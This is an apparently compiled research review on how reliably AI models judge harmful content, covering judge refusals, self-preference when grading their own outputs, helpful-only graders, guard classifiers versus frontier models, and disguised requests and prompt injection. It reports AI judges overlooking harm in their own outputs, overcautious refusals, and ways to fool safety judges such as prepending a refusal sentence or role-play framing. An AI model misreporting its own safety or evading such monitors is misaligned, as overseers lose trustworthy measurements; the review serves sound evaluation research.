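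Model judges may also rate refusals too highly. Menezes and colleagues cite work by Pasch, who found that model judges score refusals made on ethical grounds more favourably than people do. This bias is a bigger problem when a team uses the same judge to find needless refusals, because it will make an overcautious chatbot look better than it is. It matters less for verdicts on harm, since a refusal is usually safe.

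### Fixed ideas of harm

A judge can also answer every question but apply the wrong standard. Alloula and colleagues separately tested whether their 13 judges could use new information and whether they could follow a new policy.

Judges handled new information fairly well. The researchers collected 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to have learned. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. With the explanations, Llama 3.1 70B was competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges had already learned most of them. Irrelevant explanations had little negative effect.

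They did much worse with new policies. They changed far fewer verdicts than the new rules required, so at least 10% of their verdicts were wrong under those rules, and accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. This may not matter to a team whose policy resembles those of the large AI companies. But a wine merchant's chatbot has to discuss alcohol, and a judge that treats alcohol as harmful under any policy would flag the chatbot's ordinary answers.

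The researchers wrote an absurd policy, under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, to check whether the judges were simply bad at following instructions. Most judges applied it perfectly to ordinary text. They then had the judges apply it to harmful text that didn't mention ball sports, so the correct verdict was always "safe". The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, got 15% to 45% of these items wrong. Two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, also did poorly.

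This is the best evidence here that a learned idea of harm can override a judge's instructions. The task was easy, and the only possible error was to call the text unsafe. The researchers suggest that safety training creates these fixed ideas, but they didn't test the same models before safety training. Tiny Aya also has only about 3 billion parameters and may have struggled for other reasons.

Other evidence suggests that judges can adapt to some policy changes. Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some judges followed a simple change from a strict policy to a lenient one, though the study covered only four judges. Among the 13 judges, those that adapted well to one changed policy tended to adapt well to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). However, adaptable judges weren't consistently more accurate under the standard policy, so a team can't tell from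 a high score on an ordinary benchmark whether a judge will follow the team's own rules.

Some resistance to new rules may also be useful. An instruction to treat all mentions of self-harm as safe could come from a charity with good reasons or from someone trying to get harmful text past the judge, and the judge can't easily distinguish the two. Alloula's team warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information.

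### Better prompts and different access

Defenders of safety-trained judges can reply that most of these faults come from how people use the models. Prompts do make a large difference, as with the neutral labels described earlier. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Llama 2 7B was fairly well balanced on all three datasets only with the prompt that required it to explain its verdict.

A prompt can also make a model's judgments worse. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge of 400 harmful requests. The choice of judging prompt changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. A team that adjusts the prompt until the results look reasonable may only be choosing the answer it expected, so it needs human labels to know which prompt is right.

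Prompts are less likely to fix refusals. Even with the best of three prompts, Llama 2 13B refused to answer about a third of the time. The failures in *AfriGuard* happened even though the paper explicitly set the models up as judges.

If a filter causes the refusals, changing how the judge is accessed may solve the problem. A developer that grades its own model can run the judge without the filter. An outside team can ask for an exemption or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Running it locally removes the company's filter but not the model's tendency to refuse, as Llama 2 13B shows.

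### Graders without refusal training

A developer can go further and use a "helpful-only" model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), using a helpful-only model as the grader because it "showed higher precision when labeling disallowed content".

Their grader never has to decide in one step whether a response is good. It works through small questions about each response:

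1. The researchers turn their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response refuses", "the response is judgmental" and "the response complies".
2. For each statement, the grader reads the request and the response. The researchers take the probability it assigns to the word "yes" compared with "no".
3. They combine these probabilities into a score for how well the response fits the policy.
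4. During training, the chatbot earns this score on top of a separate reward for being helpful.

For example, the ideal response to a dangerous request is a refusal that isn't judgmental and doesn't comply. If the grader gives a 95% chance that a response refuses, 10% that it is judgmental and 2% that it complies, the score for "ideal" is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

The researchers then rescale this against the scores for worse kinds of response.

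Reading the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" could also help when a judge refuses to answer. A model that would write "I can't help with that" still assigns some probability to each word, so comparing the two always gives a verdict, though not necessarily a good one. This requires access to the probabilities, and a filter could still block the item.

The chatbot trained with this grader scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety. As in *Constitutional AI*, a grader without harmlessness training helped produce a safe model. Mu and colleagues also found that grading accuracy rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 94% for the largest. The 94% is probably an overestimate, because they had adjusted the grading prompts by hand on the same 518 responses they used to measure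 accuracy. But the differences between sizes suggest that a weak helpful-only model would still be a poor judge.

The higher precision suggests that refusal training can make a judge flag too much, and it is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison of graders with and without that training. It doesn't show which grader is better overall, because a judge can raise its precision by flagging only blatant cases, which lowers its recall.

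Most teams cannot follow OpenAI's example. A helpful-only model will usually comply with harmful requests, so developers have a strong reason to keep it private. Downloadable uncensored models are not a reliable substitute, since they did worse than censored ones on hate speech. An outside team will therefore usually have to pick a judge with refusal training and check what share of unsafe items it declines, which ranged from 0.1% to 71% in *AfriGuard*.

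## Do models go easier on their own harmful outputs?

Some model judges go easier on their own outputs, but others are harder on them, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging harm. The best test on harm found modest leniency, too small to change the broad ranking of the models. The bigger problem may be that a model that writes something harmful because it doesn't recognise the danger will probably pass the same text as a judge.

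Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs better than equally good outputs from others. A judge can rate its own outputs higher on average without this bias. If one chatbot gives harmful responses to 2% of requests and another to 20%, a judge built on the first chatbot should pass a larger share of its own responses than of the other's, because more of them are safe.

### Measuring self-preference on harmful outputs

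To rule out that innocent explanation, researchers can use only responses that people have labelled harmful, so that every pass is a mistake:

self-preference = share of its own harmful outputs that the judge passes − share of comparable harmful outputs from other models that it passes

If a judge passes 30% of its own harmful outputs and 20% of other models', its self-preference is 10 percentage points. But the outputs must also be equally hard to judge. Suppose a judge passes 10% of obviously harmful responses and 40% of subtly harmful ones, whoever wrote them:

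| | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own harmful outputs | 100 | 200 | 10 + 80 = 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Other models' harmful outputs | 200 | 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 of 300 (20%) |

This judge has no self-preference at all, yet the gap is the same 10 points.

Difficulty is likely to distort the comparison most for safe models, because their few harmful outputs tend to be mild and so harder to detect. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable responses to only 2.3% of the prompts. Those responses had an average severity of 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, and none reached 4. Grok 4.1 failed on 33.1% of the prompts, with an average severity of 3.96. Any judge would probably miss a larger share of Fable's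 failures than of Grok's.

One solution is to pair each harmful output with another model's response to the same request, choosing responses that are equally harmful and whose harm is equally hard to spot. Another is to keep the response the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) takes the second approach with medical answers, comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from outside judges.

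### Recognising its own text

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on summaries of news articles. They showed pairs of summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with one summary in each pair written by the model itself, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

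The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both became over 90% accurate, and the better a version was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name. They showed no clear change on the other dataset, and Llama 2 showed none on either.

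Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The recognition and preference questions also had nearly the same format, so a model trained to pick its own summary in the first may have kept picking it in the second. The label test is stronger evidence of cause, but a safety team can easily avoid label effects by hiding the names of the models it is testing.

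### Familiar text

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because the text resembles what it would write. Researchers measure this familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model gives each word a high probability. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every word a probability of 1/10.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured self-preference by comparing models' choices between two chatbot responses with people's choices. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so many of its losses may have been narrow and therefore harder to judge, which could explain part of the 52-point gap. Of the other seven models,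 two also showed a marked bias towards themselves, and three tended to underrate their own responses.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared six open models' verdicts with the perplexity each model assigned to the responses. Four of the models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, these four treated their own responses and other models' responses about equally, which suggests that familiarity explains their preference better than authorship does. However, they couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so this explanation remains untested on the model with the strongest bias.

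In one of their examples, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked to list blue items. GPT-4 began by saying that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response. A safety judge might similarly give too much credit to warnings in its own style, even when harmful advice follows them.

### Shared mistakes

Two models can also make the same mistakes. If both have learned the same wrong fact, each will accept it in the other's output, even without favouritism.

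*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Like Cohen's kappa, its metric subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it calculates that agreement from the models' accuracy alone.

For example, suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they are actually both right on 88 and both wrong on 8, the observed agreement is 0.96 and the similarity is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and the probability they assign to each option.

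Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult knowledge questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After controlling for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

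Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this holds for harm, using a judge from another model family will protect less against shared mistakes than it seems to. But the study tested only knowledge, which is different from judging harm.

### How much is real bias?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models mostly favour their own answers because those answers are better. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and programming, where correctness can be checked. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right about 97% of the time.

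But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. The paper calls this "harmful" self-preference because it harms the evaluation; the answers themselves were not dangerous. The two results are compatible because Qwen was rarely the one that was wrong. For example, if it is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and chooses its own answer in 95 of those and in 3 of the other 4, then 95 of its 98 verdicts for itself (97%) are correct.

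The same arithmetic applies when a safe chatbot grades itself. Most of its passing grades will be correct because harm is rare, but the purpose of a safety test is to find the chatbot's failures, and Chen and colleagues found the judges least reliable in those cases.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that even these figures can exaggerate the bias, because a model probably also judges badly on questions it got wrong, whoever wrote the answer. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question and repeated the test. The difference between the two results is the preference that depends on authorship.

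On average, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of the news summary test, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 67–70% of the time. Some bias remained in other tests, especially in larger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time.

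The control has a drawback for safety work. If a judge passes its own dangerous advice because it fails to detect the danger, it will also pass the same advice from another model. Its measured self-preference is then zero, even though it misses the harm. Roytburg and colleagues show whether a judge treats its own work unfairly, but a team deciding whether a model can grade itself also needs the model's raw miss rate on its own harmful outputs, compared with other judges' miss rates on the same outputs.

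Newer models vary in whether they favour their own outputs. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured themselves on general tasks, 9 marked themselves down, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down the most. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether programs passed specific tests, it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

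### Tests closer to harm

Pombal and colleagues also studied medical conversations, where some failures could hurt someone. Each of 12 judges checked responses against specific criteria. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, close to the 1.5 in the invented example (30% against 20%). Six judges had ratios above 1 and five below, with Llama 4 Maverick lowest at 0.71. Criteria about when to refer a user for emergency care were among the most prone to the bias. However, the correct verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

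*CAREBench* tests harm more directly. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each graded responses from all three of these models and two others. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,489 individual verdicts:

log-odds of a flag = constant + effect of same family + effect of the responding model + effect of the judge

The last two terms account for some models giving worse responses and some judges being stricter. The same-family effect was −0.350, so the odds of a flag were about 30% lower when the judge and the response came from the same family. A response with a 50% chance of being flagged by an unrelated judge would have about a 41% chance of being flagged by a related one.

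This effect is small compared with the gap between the best and worst of the five models. GPT-5.4's responses had a coefficient of 1.834 relative to Opus's, about five times the same-family effect. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi K2 were within 0.11 of one another, so a bias of 0.35 could easily change their order if Gemini were the only judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues combined the three judges' scores, and their broad ranking barely changed when they left Opus out or weighted the judges equally.

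The analysis doesn't use human labels, so it can't show how much of the leniency was a mistake. A judge that flags its own family less often may be missing harm or raising fewer false alarms. The leniency could also arise because a model applies the same standard when it responds and when it judges. GPT-5.4 often refused a request and then offered a "safe alternative" that still helped with the original aim. If GPT-5.4 has learned that such responses are appropriate, it may pass them from any model, but they will be most common among its own.

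*CAREBench* has the data for a better test. Parents labelled 1,021 responses from five models, so researchers could check whether each judge passed unacceptable responses from its own model family more often than those from other families. However, with only about 200 labelled responses per model, the results would be imprecise.

Two other studies found no sign of leniency, but neither could have ruled it out. For *MHSafeEval*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-graded mental-health responses that GPT-4o mini had already graded. The two judges agreed most about the GPT and Gemini counsellors, on 60% and 62% of responses, whereas they should have agreed least about those two if each judge went easier on its own family. (*MHSafeEval* predicts that self-preference would raise agreement on GPT counsellors, but leniency by only one judge would more likely lower it.) But agreement was so poor for all eight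 counsellors that a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

Becker and Jongen compared GPT-5 mini's hate speech labels with human ones on 100 texts from each of nine models. GPT-5 mini made no mistakes on texts from GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS, which come from the same developer, but neither model had produced any hate speech for it to judge leniently. The older HateBench dataset does include hate speech by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with human labels. GPT-5 mini disagreed with those labels on 6.2% of GPT-3.5's texts and 16.7% of GPT-4's, but these rates include both missed hate speech and false alarms.

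### Models labelling their own refusals

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had models label their own responses in a simpler way. They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to ten open models and to versions of those models in which they had tried to suppress refusals. Several judges then labelled each response as a refusal or not.

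SmolLM2, GLM-4 and Qwen3 answered the prompts and also acted as judges. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of the responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. Qwen3's labels also gave perfect or near-perfect refusal rates, which GPT-5's labels didn't support. In a safety test, this kind of error could hide a harmful response, because a refusal normally counts as safe.

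Several judges made the opposite error on responses from the modified models, counting too few refusals. Their errors changed with the responses, but the judges were always the original models, so the result doesn't show that removing a model's refusals makes it a worse judge.

These comparisons used GPT-5's judgments as the reference, but GPT-5 can also be wrong. Two people checked only 200 responses, 10 from each of the 20 systems. GPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98, but counts can match even when GPT-5 misjudges individual responses, because opposite errors can cancel out.

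The study is also only indirect evidence of self-preference. Labeling a response a refusal isn't the same as judging whether it is harmful. A judge that labels nearly everything a refusal may also be reacting to the harmful prompt, and would then make the same mistake with other models' responses. Agnihotri and colleagues show that a model's report of its own refusals can be badly wrong, so the report needs checking before a team uses it as a safety record.

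### When a blind spot hides its own results

A model that grades itself can look safer than it is, because blind spots like the wrong medicine dose described earlier can lead it to give a harmful answer and then miss the harm when judging it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It doesn't recognise the danger in 60 of those, but would recognise it in the other 40 if asked. When it judges its own answers, it passes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 58 harmful answers in total. If it flags no harmless answers, it reports a harm rate of 4.2% instead of 10%. An outside judge that misses 20% of each group would report 8%.

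A model that grades its own outputs could therefore get a good safety record because it judges harm poorly. A study that measured harmlessness this way could rank the worst judges as the safest models and find a negative link between harmlessness and judging accuracy where none exists.

How often this happens with harm is unknown. The earlier tests with disguised requests showed that models often recognise the harm they produce when asked to judge it, so blind spots can't explain every harmful response. The work on shared mistakes makes the problem plausible, and *CAREBench* found leniency consistent with it. But no study appears to have used human labels to compare how often judges miss harm in their own outputs and in matched harmful outputs from other models.

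Such a study would be hardest to run on the safest models. It would need about 290 harmful outputs from the judge and 290 from other models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%. Collecting the judge's 290 would take about 12,600 prompts at Claude Fable 5's failure rate in *CAREBench*.

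## Do small fine-tuned classifiers judge harm better than frontier models?

Small guard models now match the best general models at spotting plainly harmful text, and they are several times faster. General models usually do better when a request is disguised or written in a language the guard models barely learned. The studies most favourable to guard models tested them on material close to their training data or compared them only with small general models.

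Guard models are useful evidence here because they can be equally harmless but differ in accuracy. A model that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" can't give anyone dangerous instructions, yet in one Chinese test, the recall of seven guard models ranged from 23% to 64%. Most of the evidence compares different models, but one study also trained general models to refuse unsafe requests and checked whether their judgement improved.

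### How a guard model is made

Developers usually build a guard model in four steps:

1. They write a policy that lists the kinds of harm to detect. NVIDIA's Aegis, for example, covers 13 risk categories, according to *Opir* (2026), a paper on efficient safety classifiers.
2. They collect requests and responses and label each one under the policy. The labels can come from people or from a larger model. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, describes one training set that includes question-and-answer pairs labelled by GPT-4.
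3. They fine-tune a small language model on the labelled examples. Llama Guard 3 started as Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard as Mistral 7B, and ShieldGemma as Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.
4. The finished model reads a request, a response or both, and returns a verdict. WildGuard returns three, on whether the request is malicious, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

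*GLiGuard* (2026) describes most well-known guard models as following an instruction to sort text into a fixed list of harms.

A guard model also assigns a probability to each possible verdict. If it answers "Yes" for harmful and "No" for harmless, the probability of harm is:

p(harm) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, p(harm) is 0.75. A team can choose how high this number must be before the model flags a text. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. Some models have this choice built in. Aegis comes in defensive and permissive versions, and Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a team can count as safe or unsafe.

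The starting model doesn't have to be a safe assistant, or even an assistant. *AfriGuard* trained a classifier from a 270-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't write it.

### The first classifiers and GPT-4

The best-known early classifier comes from HarmBench, the safety test described earlier. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to decide whether a response carried out a particular harmful request. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) notes that they reported results comparable to GPT-4's on a human-labelled validation set.

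*JailbreakBench* (2024) found that a general model could judge harm about as well as a fine-tuned classifier. It compared six judges on 200 responses to adversarial prompts and 100 harmless examples. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of all harmless items, largely because of its errors on the 100 harmless examples. *JailbreakBench* chose Llama 3 70B with a written prompt as its judge instead, because it was comparable to GPT-4 and anyone could download it.

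*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) made a different choice on similar evidence. Two of its researchers labelled 2,000 responses by hand without knowing which attack or model had produced them. Against their labels, HarmBench's classifier and a prompted Llama 3 70B were about equally accurate, and Llama missed less harm. Llama did this well only after the researchers added a list of harm categories to its prompt. They still used the classifier for their main results, citing its accuracy.

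StrongREJECT exists both as a small fine-tuned model and as a written rubric for a general model. It is meant to catch "empty" successes, in which an attacked model stops refusing but gives no useful help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that the evaluator agreed with people better than earlier methods did, and that those methods greatly overstated how well attacks worked. Alloula and colleagues cite the work as evidence that putting a rubric in the prompt can beat fine-tuning a model for the task, so it doesn't favour classifiers in general.

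SORRY-Bench also has a fine-tuned judge. *MetaBreak* (2025) checked 50 of its verdicts by hand for each attack method, half of which the judge had labeled successes and half failures. The paper found the judge reasonably reliable but suspected that it gave too much weight to the end of a response. A response that gives harmful instructions and ends with a warning could then be judged harmless.

### When "harmful" also means useful

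*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested judges against a stricter definition of harm. A response counts as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and would help someone carry it out. A response that says "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" but gives no guide therefore counts as harmless.

For each harmful request, a judge scores four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless responses are safe, three are off-topic and two are useless. The judge then earns points as follows:

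score = 0.5 × A × (1 + B)

A is 1 if every harmful response scores higher than every safe one, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if every harmful response also scores higher than all the off-topic and useless ones, 0.5 if the closest comparison is a tie, and 0 if any of these harmless responses scores higher. The table gives the average over all requests and three of the separate comparisons.

| Judge | Overall | Harmful above refusals | Harmful above off-topic | Harmful above empty agreement |
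|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's rubric | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's prompt | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o did better than every ready-made classifier when it had a good prompt. With the two weaker prompts that Yang and colleagues tried, it scored 0.51 and 0.56, below GPTFuzzer's classifier.

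A classifier scores zero on a request if it misses even one of the four harmful responses, so the low scores don't mean that the classifiers miss half of all harm. If misses are independent, a classifier that catches 87% of harmful responses catches all four only 57% of the time (0.87⁴). HarmBench's score of 0.58 against refusals is therefore consistent with a recall of about 87%.

How much the other errors matter depends on the use. ShieldGemma separated harmful responses from refusals perfectly, but it scored off-topic and useless responses too high. Blocking an empty "Sure, here is a guide" would do little damage in a chatbot filter, but the same error would inflate a measurement of how often attacks succeed.

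ROUGE, a formula from the 2000s, scored 0.82, the highest of the existing methods. It measures what share of the words in a known harmful answer reappear in the response to the same request. Nothing in the formula represents harm, and it works only on a fixed test for which someone has already written the harmful answers. But its result shows that a method can score well on a harm benchmark without anything resembling harmlessness.

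### What a little training adds

Yang and colleagues then used the best word-matching formulas to build training data and fine-tuned a classifier on 300 examples. The classifier did better than all the existing judges on *HarmMetric Eval*. It also did better on HarmBench's validation set, where HarmBench's own classifier should have had an advantage.

The HarmBench result is more convincing. The same team wrote the definition of harm, built *HarmMetric Eval* and trained the classifier to fit that definition, so its high score on that benchmark is unsurprising. Training on only 300 examples probably taught the model where to draw the line between harmful and harmless, rather than much about dangerous subjects.

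In another experiment, from 2026, narrow training let a small model detect a difference that a much larger one missed. A 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 learned to score text by training on about 1,800 examples of secure and insecure code. It then scored two chatbots' answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy. One chatbot had been trained to write secure code and the other to write insecure code. Training on insecure code can make a model's advice subtly worse on unrelated subjects. The small model gave the insecure-code chatbot's answers slightly worse scores on average. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the same small model without the training could distinguish the two chatbots.

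On code, the scorer picked out the worse chatbot's work about 66% of the time, and Sonnet about 64%. But the scorer missed a type of vulnerability that wasn't in its training examples, and Sonnet caught it. The experiment measured whether a judge could tell which chatbot had written an answer, and people didn't label the answers for harm, so the scorer may have picked up on a difference in style that has little to do with harm.

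### One classifier against three prompted models

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) reports that HarmBench's classifier appears to decisively outperform three general models given a short written instruction. The test used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people labelled each response, and their majority verdict was the reference label. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

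| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

People judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The classifier would therefore somewhat overstate the attacks' success, while Qwen2.5 3B would make them look almost harmless. Qwen2.5 3B was right on 57% of the responses, barely more than the 55% a judge would get by calling every response safe.

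The classifier was also harder to mislead with superficial changes. Gao took harmful responses that each judge had caught and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part intact. At least one of these additions changed the general models' verdicts on 57% to 100% of those responses, but the classifier's on only 3.4%. The 100% is for Qwen2.5 3B, which had caught only 16 responses. Adding one sentence of refusal at the start changed 39% to 88% of the general models' verdicts.

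Two people checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge, and all 80 were still harmful. They initially disagreed about five, and in two of those cases the opening refusal had also misled one of them.

An attacker with access to the classifier's internal workings did much better, changing the verdict on 21 of 30 harmful responses that the classifier had confidently flagged. This is a realistic risk because anyone can download the classifier.

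The classifier may not resist deeper changes of style. It caught much less harm after Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, whereas Gao's fictional framing changed only 1.5% of its verdicts, probably because Gao left the harmful text unchanged.

Gao's comparison is too uneven to support the recommendation to prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted model. HarmBench's developers built the validation set to check this classifier, so it uses the requests and definition of harm that the classifier was made for. The general models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao didn't adjust the instructions to suit them. Gao left frontier models to future work.

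Gao's instructions probably account for part of the result. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B recognised 97% of harmful requests, yet in Gao's test it caught only 17% of harmful responses. Judging a response is harder than judging a request, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Gao told the models to act as a "strict" classifier and asked whether the response "actually" complied by providing harmful content. This wording may have led them to answer "Yes" only in the most blatant cases.

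### Head to head with frontier models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides the fairest comparison with frontier models. It tested 33 judges from 17 developers, including guard models and recent versions of GPT, Claude and Grok. None of its three authors works for a company that sells guard models. The table shows the five judges that caught the largest number of harmful responses.

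| Judge | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per response | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | general | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard | guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |

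None of the differences in recall between the guard models and the general models in this table is statistically significant. The results for requests were similar, with Qwen3Guard at 94.9% and gpt-oss-120b at 93.5%.

The practical differences are speed and cost. Qwen3Guard would take under two hours and cost about $4 to grade 50,000 customer-service answers one at a time, while GPT-5.2 would take about 16 hours and cost about $48. The team could easily afford either for a single evaluation. An extra second per answer matters much more for a filter that has to check every message before a customer sees it.

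Ministral 3B's results also show that Gao's findings don't hold for all small general models. Ministral 3B is about the size of Gao's weakest judge, which caught 6% of harmful responses, but it is newer and was evaluated on a different test with a different prompt.

The test was easy, though. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content. The harmful responses all came from a model with little safety training, and one researcher checked 200 of the 1,000. Harmful responses always followed harmful requests and harmless responses always followed harmless ones, so a judge that could see the request could get a high score without reading the response. The test doesn't show whether these judges would judge a safe refusal of a dangerous request to be harmless, and such refusals are among the most common items in real safety evaluations.

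Waibl and colleagues also found that familiar text can inflate a general model's score, as it can a classifier's. In their first run, Ministral 3B scored about 97%, well ahead of the other judges, but they noticed that an uncensored model from the same family had written part of the test. After another model reworded those items, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other judges' scores barely changed.

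### Disguised requests

General models did better than specialised detectors on disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues disguised both harmful and harmless requests with techniques attackers use, such as role-play or encoded text. The specialised detectors wrongly flagged harmless requests at a median rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%.

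The detectors seem to react to the disguise instead of the request inside it. This would be acceptable for a team that wants to block every disguised request, but it makes the detectors poor judges of harm. The result doesn't apply directly to guard models such as Qwen3Guard, because Waibl and colleagues tested specialised systems only on their main purpose, and all five in this part were built to detect attacks.

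Dedicated detectors were better than general models at spotting prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were asked about harm, and a hidden instruction isn't necessarily harmful in itself, so a more suitable prompt might narrow the gap.

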